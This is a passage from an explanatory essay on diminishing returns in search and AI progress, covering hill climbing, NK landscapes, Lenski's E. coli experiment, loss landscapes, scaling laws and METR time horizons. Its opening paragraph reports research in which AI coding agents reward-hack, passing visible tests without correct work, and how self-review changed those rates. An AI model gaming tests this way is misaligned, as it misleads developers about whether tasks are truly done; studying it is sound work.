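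Showing the agent better tests had mixed results. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. They think better tests help when an agent could write the right program but lacks the information to do so, and may not help when the task is too hard for it. Asking agents to review their own work for reward hacking also had mixed results. The best version reduced the rate of reward hacking on the graphics-chip tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on a set of scheduling and packing problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

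If developers repeatedly choose the version with the best score on held-out tests, they start to select for luck and for gaps in those tests too, and they need new held-out tests to check the result.

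## Why step-by-step search stalls below the best design

Even with perfect tests, a developer who relies on hill climbing can end up at a local optimum far below the best design.

### Hill climbing on eight designs

Suppose an engineer wants a web server with three on/off settings to deliver as many pages per second as possible. The table gives invented speeds for all eight designs. Two designs are neighbours if they differ in one setting.

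| Settings switched on | Pages per second | Neighbours that are faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2 |
| Caching | 60 | 0 |
| Compression | 55 | 2 |
| Batching | 45 | 3 |
| Caching and compression | 58 | 2 |
| Caching and batching | 52 | 2 |
| Compression and batching | 57 | 1 |
| All three | 90 | 0 |

The engineer starts with everything off and tries each setting on its own. Caching gives the largest gain, so she keeps it and reaches 60. Adding compression would then reduce the speed to 58, adding batching would reduce it to 52, and switching caching off would return it to 50. Hill climbing therefore stops at 60, a third below the best design.

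She would have done better by starting with a smaller gain. If she had switched on compression first (55), the best next change would have been caching (58), and then batching (90).

The local optimum exists because the settings interact. Batching reduces the speed by 8 pages a second when only caching is on, but increases it by 32 when caching and compression are both on. If each setting always changed the speed by the same amount, there would be only one peak and hill climbing would find it.

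### The NK model

In *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, Kauffman and Levin (1987) studied how evolution climbs a fitness landscape by single mutations, and noted that their theory also applies to optimisation in general. Their NK model lets researchers control how much the parts of a design interact.

A design has N parts, each in one of two states. Each part contributes a random number between 0 and 1, which depends on the part's own state and the states of K other parts. The design's performance is the average of these contributions. If K is 2, each contribution depends on three states, which have eight possible combinations, so the model draws eight random numbers for each part.

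When K = 0, the parts don't interact, so the searcher can put each one in its better state separately and there is only one peak. About half the parts start in the wrong state, so a climb takes about N/2 steps (*Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?*, 2007).

When K = N − 1, changing any part changes every contribution, so a design's performance reveals nothing about its neighbours'. A design is a peak if it is better than all N of its neighbours. Each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). There are 2ᴺ designs, so the expected number of peaks is

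2ᴺ/(N + 1)

For N = 3 this gives 2, the same number as in the server example. For N = 20 it gives about 49,900. If the searcher can also change two parts at once, each design has 210 neighbours instead of 20, so each step takes about ten times as much testing, but the expected number of peaks falls only to about 5,000.

Real designs fall between these extremes. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) describes a landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 that has 296 peaks among its 65,536 designs. With K = 15, we would expect about 3,900 peaks.

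The number of peaks can make a landscape look harder to search than it is. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, simulated a landscape with N = 256 and K = 1 that had about 70 trillion peaks. But a typical peak differed from the best design in only 40 to 75 parts, while two random designs differ in 128 on average. Most peaks also had similar heights. Durrett and Limic attribute the clustering to what they call cut points, parts that have the same best state whatever state their neighbours are in. Cut points divide the landscape into small problems that a searcher can solve separately, much as modules divide a program.

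Strong interaction does more harm in large designs. The table gives approximate performance when K = N − 1, calculated from the model's definition. A random design scores 0.5 on average.

| Parts (N) | Average peak | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.8 |

As the design grows, hill climbing ends at a design little better than a random one, although a much better one still exists. Researchers call this the complexity catastrophe. With K = 0, by contrast, the single peak averages 0.67 however many parts there are. According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, large designs avoid the catastrophe only if K stays small. Dividing a program into modules keeps K small, so the model's worst case is a poor guide to well-organised software.

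### Why better neighbours become scarce

Improvements become harder to find well before the search reaches a peak. Kauffman and Levin worked out how this happens when K = N − 1. Suppose a search starts from the worst design and moves to the first better neighbour it finds. All the neighbours are better at first. On average, the first step takes the search halfway up the ranking of all designs, so only half of its new neighbours are better. The next step covers half the remaining distance and leaves a quarter of them, and so on. With 1,000 neighbours, the averages are roughly:

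| Improvements so far | Better neighbours | Trials needed to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 500 | 2 |
| 3 | 125 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 9 | 2 | 512 |

Each improvement takes twice as many trials as the one before and moves the design half as far up the ranking. The search runs out of better neighbours after about ten steps (log₂ 1,000). If it always moves to the best neighbour, it stops after fewer than two steps on average.

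This result weakens Chalmers's argument that a space with enormously many dimensions offers enormously many paths upward. On this landscape, a design with a million neighbours allows only about 20 improvements, ten more than a design with a thousand. Extra dimensions help much more when neighbouring designs perform similarly, because a good design is then likely to have other good ones nearby.

Kauffman and Levin compared their prediction with the immune system, which improves antibodies by mutation and selection. The relevant stretch of an antibody gene has about 1,000 single-letter neighbours, so the theory predicts at most about ten improvements. Studies had found six to eight changes. This is a weak test, because the prediction hardly depends on the number of neighbours, and even 200 would give about eight improvements.

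Improvements also become harder to find when there is no local optimum below the best design. Suppose a design has 100 independent parts and 50 are in the wrong state. An engineer who tries changing parts at random needs two trials on average to find the first improvement and 100 to find the last. A rise in the number of trials per improvement is therefore not evidence that the search is approaching a local optimum.

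### Record highs in random draws

Progress can slow even when there is no landscape to climb. Suppose a team tests designs at random and keeps the best so far. Each design is an independent draw from the same distribution. The tenth draw has a one in ten chance of being the highest so far, because each of the ten is equally likely to be the highest. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of record highs in n draws:

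1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The expected number of records is about 5.2 for 100 draws and 9.8 for 10,000, so the next 9,900 draws produce fewer records on average than the first 100. These figures hold for any continuous distribution, whether or not it has an upper limit.

A graph of the best score so far looks much the same for this team as for a hill climber stuck on a false summit. The team can still set a record if it keeps drawing, but the hill climber has to try larger changes or start somewhere else. If the design has only three settings, she can test every neighbour and find out that she is stuck. A large program has too many possible edits to test them all, so a long period without progress could mean either that the search is stuck or that improvements have become rare.

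The formula can also show that a search is doing better than random draws. If contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had drawn training programs independently from a fixed distribution, 77 records would have taken about 10³³ attempts. They needed far fewer because each record built on the one before.

### How connections between parts slow improvement

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney et al., 2009) links a technology's rate of improvement to how interconnected its design is. In the paper's model, a technology has many components, each with a cost. An engineer picks a component and redesigns it, which also changes the components connected to it. All d components in this group get new random costs, and the engineer keeps the change only if it reduces the group's total cost.

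Suppose engineers have already cut every component's cost to a tenth of its starting value, and a random redesign of one component has a one in ten chance of being cheaper still. If a change affects three components, the chance that all three get cheaper is one in 1,000. The group's total can fall without all three getting cheaper, but the chance of success shrinks in about the same way as costs fall. On average, cost follows a power law:

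cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(dγ))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts in total when d = 1, eight times as many when d = 3, and 1,024 times as many when d = 10. Connections therefore slow improvement sharply but don't stop it, because a cheaper version of each component always exists. If some components have more connections than others, a few of them can hold back the whole design.

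McNerney and colleagues suggest that engineers could speed up long-term improvement by reducing the connections between components. Their prediction comes from a model of random search, but engineers don't usually choose changes at random. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that such models leave out the exchange between science and technology. A scientific discovery can give engineers options outside the original set, as a new algorithm does in software.

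### Lenski's bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski started the best-known long test of step-by-step search in 1988. He put the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli* into 12 flasks. Each day, his team moves 1% of each population to fresh liquid with a little sugar, where the bacteria multiply for about 6.6 generations until the sugar runs out. Mutation changes the bacteria in small steps, and natural selection favours the changes that help. The team freezes samples every 500 generations so it can later make evolved bacteria compete with their ancestors. It measures fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates in that competition.

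Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two formulas that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations (t is the number of generations):

- With a ceiling: fitness = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)
- Power law: fitness = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

| Generations | Fitness with a ceiling | Fitness under the power law |
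|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law and the formula with a ceiling differ by only about 1% at 20,000 generations, so telling them apart took a long experiment and many measurements. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, fitness rose by 5.1% on average. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the formula with a ceiling 1.3%. Both curves had been fitted to data that included the first half of this period, but the power law was also closer for the last 10,000 generations alone, when fitness rose by 2.7% against predictions of 1.7% and 0.5%.

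Fitness may still have an upper limit, but if it does, the bacteria had not come close enough for it to show. The experiment has since passed 80,000 generations, and the team running it at that point was "pretty sure" that fitness had reached a new high, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*.

Earlier researchers had expected a plateau. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) wrote in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations* that the most consistent result of two decades of such experiments was that fitness levels off in a constant environment. Some of those plateaus may have been growth too slow for shorter experiments to detect.

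The gains shrank partly because better neighbours became scarcer. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024) measured the effects of disrupting each gene in turn in bacteria from across 50,000 generations. The share of harmful mutations changed little, but the most beneficial mutations became much rarer. By contrast, Silander and colleagues found that beneficial mutations became much more common in viruses whose fitness was falling. Beneficial mutations also tend to help less in bacteria that are already fit, and some are lost when lineages with different beneficial mutations compete.

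One of the nine populations may have evolved into a poor region of the fitness landscape. It had the lowest fitness at 40,000 generations, which should have left it the most room to improve, but it gained only 2.5% over the next 20,000. It also had unusually many mutations in which a piece of DNA copies itself into a gene. Across the experiment, *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability* found that such mutations were associated with higher fitness in the first 4,000 generations and lower fitness later. Lenski and colleagues suggest that these mutations, which often disable a gene, may leave less room for fine adjustment, but they call this a conjecture.

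More mutations helped, though not in proportion. Three populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the others', and these three had the highest fitness. But between generations 40,000 and 60,000, their fitness rose by 5.9% on average, compared with 4.7% for the other six. Most of their extra mutations would have been useless or harmful.

The slowdown also depends on the goal staying the same. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026) reports that bacteria gained 56% in fitness in 1,000 generations when nitrogen was scarce, while Lenski's populations needed at least 20,000 generations for similar gains.

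The main trend also does not depend on one way of measuring fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the data using growth per day instead of per generation and found the same long-term trend, although the ranking of the 12 populations changed at almost every point. However, fitness here means success in competition. *The stagnation paradox* (2021) points out that the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone.

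This experiment supports the engineering argument that gains shrink under step-by-step search, but not the claim that such search soon stops making progress. Evolution cannot plan ahead or redesign a cell from scratch, yet it was still finding improvements after 60,000 generations.

### Escaping a false summit

An engineer can start again from a random design. In the server example, six of the eight starting points lead to the best design if she always moves to the fastest neighbour, so three random starts have only a 1.6% chance of missing it. On a large landscape, the best designs may be much harder to reach. Each restart there is an independent draw from a fixed distribution of peaks, so the record formula applies and 100 restarts set only about five records. Each restart also repeats the whole climb, which for a mature program means rewriting it and finding all the bugs again.

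Another method, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a change that makes the design worse. Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 1983 and named it after the slow cooling of metal. The search accepts a loss of size L with probability e^(−L/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. On the server's false summit, switching on compression lowers the rate by 2 pages a second. The search accepts this loss 37% of the time when T = 2, but only 2% of the time when T = 0.5. After that, switching on batching leads to the best design. The search takes longer because it tests many worse designs along the way. If the temperature falls too fast, the method becomes ordinary hill climbing and gets stuck.

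A search can also keep a population of designs and combine parts of the best ones. A hundred designs need a hundred times as much testing in each round, and they may all become similar and end up on the same peak. Lenski's flasks show why variety can be worth the extra testing. Only one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, another substance in the liquid, and this took more than 30,000 generations, so an experiment with one flask would probably have missed it.

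Novelty search rewards designs for behaving differently from earlier ones, whether or not they perform better. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it in 2011 on simulated robots in a maze. When they rewarded robots for ending up near the exit, the search usually got stuck in dead ends close to it. Novelty search nearly always solved the maze, because once robots had explored the dead ends, only those that went somewhere new were rewarded. It did badly when the researchers opened the maze's outer wall, since robots could then behave in endless new ways by wandering outside. The method therefore needs a limited space of behaviours, or a good way to choose which differences to reward.

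Engineers can also practise what Chalmers called hill-leaping. For example, a programmer who understands a problem can replace a slow algorithm with a fast one. The third premise of the engineering argument, that search by small improvements ends at a local optimum, therefore has little bearing on teams that understand their product well.

### Local optima in neural networks

Training a neural network is a form of hill climbing. Engineers usually picture it upside down, with the network's error, or *loss*, as height. Each training step calculates the slope and adjusts all the weights to move slightly downhill. Researchers long worried that training would get stuck in a poor local minimum, the equivalent of a false summit.

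Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that the main difficulty was saddle points rather than local minima. A *saddle point* is a level point where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, as it does at a mountain pass. For a rough idea of why saddle points are more common than local minima, suppose the ground at a level point is equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others. With 20 directions, the chance that it rises in all of them is about one in a million. With millions of weights, the chance is practically zero. The directions in a real network aren't independent, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on results from statistical physics and on experiments.

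Training can slow so much in the nearly flat region around a saddle point that the saddle point looks like a local minimum. A developer who sees the error stop falling may therefore be wrong to conclude that training has finished. Dauphin and colleagues proposed a method for leaving saddle points quickly and found that it trained several networks better than standard methods.

In 2018, Felix Draxler and colleagues and, separately, Timur Garipov and colleagues found further evidence against isolated minima. Each group trained the same kind of image-recognition network several times from different random starting points. The error rose steeply along a straight line between two trained networks, but both groups found curved paths along which it stayed almost as low as at the ends. The trained networks were therefore more like points on one connected valley floor than separate pits. Neither result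 shows that no lower error is possible, or that a network with low error in training will do well on new data.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), by Alexander Theus and colleagues, extends this picture to language models. Different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units inside a network, together with their connections, does not change its output. After lining up matching parts of independently trained networks, the researchers found straight paths between the networks with little or no rise in error, including between small language models of the GPT-2 type. Some of the apparent barriers between solutions had come from describing the same solution in different ways.

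In a 2025 machine learning conference paper, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared the loss landscape of language models to a steep-sided valley with a gently sloping river. While training takes large steps, the weights move downstream but also bounce between the valley's sides, which keeps the error high. When the steps get smaller, the weights settle towards the river and the error drops sharply. So a flat stretch in the error curve can hide progress that a later change in settings reveals.

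### Choosing among discrete designs

The older concern about local optima applies more when developers choose between separate designs, such as two ways of storing data or two sets of instructions for an agent. Often no intermediate design exists, so developers can't get from one to the other through a series of small improvements. They have to build and test each alternative.

For a network with a billion weights, training can calculate the slope in all billion directions with about three times the work of running the network once, whereas testing a billion separate edits to a program would take a billion runs. One wrong character can also stop a program from working, while a tiny change to one weight usually changes a network's output very little.

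The harness around a model, the layout of a network and its training method all consist of discrete choices like these. An AI agent that rewrites its own code must also choose between hill climbing and the more demanding remedies.

Language models can make the search more efficient by proposing larger and better-chosen changes than random search would. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs, automatic tests score the results, and further changes start from a varied population of programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when using Strassen's 1969 method twice. The earlier method had stood for 56 years. The task suited automatic search because a computer can check a proposed method exactly and almost at once. Developers can try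 far fewer methods of training large models, because each test is so expensive.

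## What further accuracy costs in machine learning, and what it is worth

Because large training runs are expensive, researchers train small models and use the results to predict how a large one will perform. The predictions follow a regular pattern in which halving the reducible part of a model's error takes many times more computing.

### Scaling laws

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure its error, or loss, by taking −ln of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averaging over a large amount of text. A *scaling law* relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

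L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The researchers estimated the other values by fitting the formula to their training runs. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, because text is never fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is".

A company needs 2^(1/a) times as much of the input to halve a term with exponent a. That is about 10 times as much if the exponent is 0.3, and about 1,000 times if it is 0.1.

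*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a collection of web pages and found exponents of about 0.35, with E = 1.87, A = 521 and B = 1,488. The first row of the table applies these values to a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of data. Each later row multiplies the weights and tokens by 7.1, which halves the A and B terms. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so each row needs 51 times as much as the one before. The last column is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token.

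| Computing | Loss above E | Total loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 2.02 | 13.2% |
| 51 | 0.078 | 1.95 | 14.3% |
| 2,600 | 0.039 | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.87 | 15.4% |

Returns diminish steeply when measured by loss, and the remaining gain is small. But loss does not measure what a model can do. A fall from 2.02 to 1.95 could include both better guesses at common words, which hardly matter, and the first correct steps in a long calculation.

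The third row is also a long extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones, with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

An earlier scaling law, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), led companies to build models that were too large for their data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Kaplan and colleagues had worked out the best balance between model size and data from the early stages of training rather than from finished runs. Large models of the time, such as GPT-3, had only one or two tokens of data per weight, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 was best. Correcting the balance gave companies a lower loss for the same amount of computing. Many now train smaller models on more than 20 tokens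 per weight, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that growth in this kind of training stalled and that companies have relied more on *reinforcement learning* since late 2024. In this second stage of training, the model attempts many problems, and its weights are adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in subjects where answers are harder to check.

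In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues modelled the share of problems that a model solves, R, as an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of computing that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B do not have the same meaning as in the previous formula.)

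Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, M is 10,000 hours on one chip and B is 1. It scores 40% after 10,000 hours, 52% after 40,000, 57.6% after 160,000 and 59.4% after 640,000. Computing time quadruples at each step, but the gain falls from 12 percentage points to less than 2.

Researchers may not be able to tell whether a training run is approaching such a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. Both fitted the measured results almost perfectly, because the S-curve flattens only at amounts of computing far beyond most experiments. In mathematics, both also reliably predicted results for up to twice the computing already used, but predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. Lenski's team had the same difficulty telling whether the fitness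 of its bacteria was approaching a ceiling.

### Ord's argument about longer reasoning

A company can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer before each one. Ord compared this method with reinforcement learning in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published benchmark results. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more computing on each answer takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points to the score, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds half as many points as a tenfold increase in reasoning.

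Ord argues that companies could afford such increases only because they began with very little reinforcement learning. A company that spends $10,000 on it can increase this 10,000-fold for $100 million, but a second 10,000-fold increase would cost $1 trillion. He therefore expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning. *How well does RL scale*, a forum version of the essay, gives an example in which reinforcement learning let a model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and the extra length produced much more of the gain than the training did on its own.

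A company that improves a model through training pays once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but if it improves the model's answers through longer reasoning, it pays more for every answer. If training costs $100 million and the model gives 10 billion answers, training adds one cent to the cost of each answer. If the reasoning for an answer also costs one cent, making the reasoning 100 times longer raises its cost to a dollar per answer, however many customers there are.

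Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. This doesn't refute Ord's claim about the most capable models, because the cost of an old capability can fall while the newest one gets more expensive. Epoch AI also notes that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, which makes Ord's factor of 10,000 very uncertain, especially since a better training method could change it.

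### How better algorithms lower the cost

Scaling laws describe one way of training a model. When researchers find a better way, they can reach the same loss with less computing. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would have the same effect as the 51-fold increase in the table above in just under four years. Across the confidence interval, the time ranges from about two and a half years to more than six and a half.

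These gains are larger for larger models. Ho and colleagues' work implied a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the advances on small models and surveyed estimates for others, but could account for less than a 100-fold improvement. Most of the difference came from methods that help more at larger scales, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A researcher with a small budget has therefore benefited much less from algorithmic progress than a large company.

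Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary even more. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Later that year, Gundlach and colleagues estimated in *The Price of Progress* that prices were falling five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, they attributed about a threefold annual improvement to algorithms. Only this last figure is an estimate of technical efficiency, because companies can also cut prices by accepting smaller profits.

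Prices have continued to fall. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old, at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). These are OpenAI's own figures and cover only one benchmark. The price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens.

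Spending on the most capable systems has risen. OpenAI's median researcher used about $1,500 worth of AI agents a day in September 2026 and $2,400 in October, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The heaviest-using tenth of staff used about $23,000 a day. Researchers were also running more agents for longer, so these figures do not show that any particular task became more expensive. Ord goes further in another essay, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, arguing that agents can do longer and longer tasks but that the cost of those tasks may be growing even faster than their length.

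### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy can be worth far more than they appear. Suppose a task has many steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the longest task that the model can complete at that rate:

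t = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same reliability. A customer who wants a model to carry out whole projects may therefore value the later gains more than the earlier ones.

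Measuring models by task length instead of accuracy is a change of scale, like counting a medical program's errors instead of its correct answers. For accurate models, the number of steps they can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. But errors are no easier to remove, and if the error rate falls as a power law of effort with an exponent of 0.3, doubling the task length still takes about ten times the effort. If some errors are impossible to remove, task length also has a maximum. For example, a model whose error rate can't fall below one in 1,000 steps can't pass 693 steps at 50% success unless it can find and correct its mistakes.

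### Experiments with running totals

Sinha and colleagues measured how reliably models carry out a plan by using a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number from −99 to 99 beside each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run by the fifteenth turn. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although there was little room to improve on a single step. The researchers tested at most four sizes from each model family, too few to establish a scaling law.

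They then tested whether earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. They replaced the model's previous answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history was correct, which suggests that length alone reduces it, and fell further as the share of errors rose. The largest models, with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfectly accurate after a correct history but less accurate after a faulty one. This is probably because language models are trained to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so they are likely to follow errors with more errors.

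This effect begins only after the first mistake, so it cannot shorten an error-free run. It matters on projects where an early mistake can be repaired, because the model may make several more before anyone finds the first. This may partly explain why the agents in FeatureArc so often failed again after failing a stage.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept a stable accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because the models' context no longer included their earlier reasoning. Removing the history also helped models that did not reason first, but telling them to check their answers was only a partial fix.

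Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step had the same independent chance of error, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. Their accuracy per step would have differed by only 0.04 percentage points, even though GPT-5's longest task was five times as long.

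Real projects can go wrong in more ways than this task, but they also allow corrections. An ordinary program could do these sums perfectly, and all the models in the experiment are more than a year old. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for reliable long projects.

### METR's time horizons

In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability.

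METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025), a doubling about every five months. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours" in 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the overall rise remained.

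The latest figures are imprecise because METR has few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and the confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers almost a year of progress. METR had already expanded its set of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

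As with rare failures, measuring a better system costs more, because it requires longer tasks, which are expensive to add to a benchmark. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons kept growing quickly after they passed 30 minutes, which suggests that the models' underlying ability was improving faster than before.

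The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, about as large as the differences between individual people, would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single figure in hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which remains untested.

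Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) updates METR's measurements with a new set that includes much longer tasks and some that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

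### Why 80% is much harder than 50%

If a model made errors at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, as in the table of step accuracies. The gap in METR's results is wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is at most about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work fit the simple formula even less well. By autumn 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. At a constant error rate, doubling the length of the task would have cut success from 46% to about 21%. Success falls more slowly because the tasks differ in kind as well as length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run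 and serve models. To reach 80% overall, OpenAI would have to improve the agents where they are weakest, and making them slightly more accurate at everything may not be enough.

Naam, a writer on technology, calculates from these records that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Google's figure is about nine minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is partly because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Benchmark tasks also tend to have clear instructions and results that a computer can check.

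Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI. On real tasks from Epoch's work, none of six models met the standard it expects of its employees, although two of them led its index of AI capabilities.

These results show that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what companies can delegate without checking, but they are weaker evidence that progress is slowing. OpenAI's success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks was 13% in March 2026, so it nearly tripled within the year. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning becomes a large part of companies' computing budgets and they can no longer increase it so quickly. Ord's argument implies the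 same, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

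## Whether trained models break when they are changed

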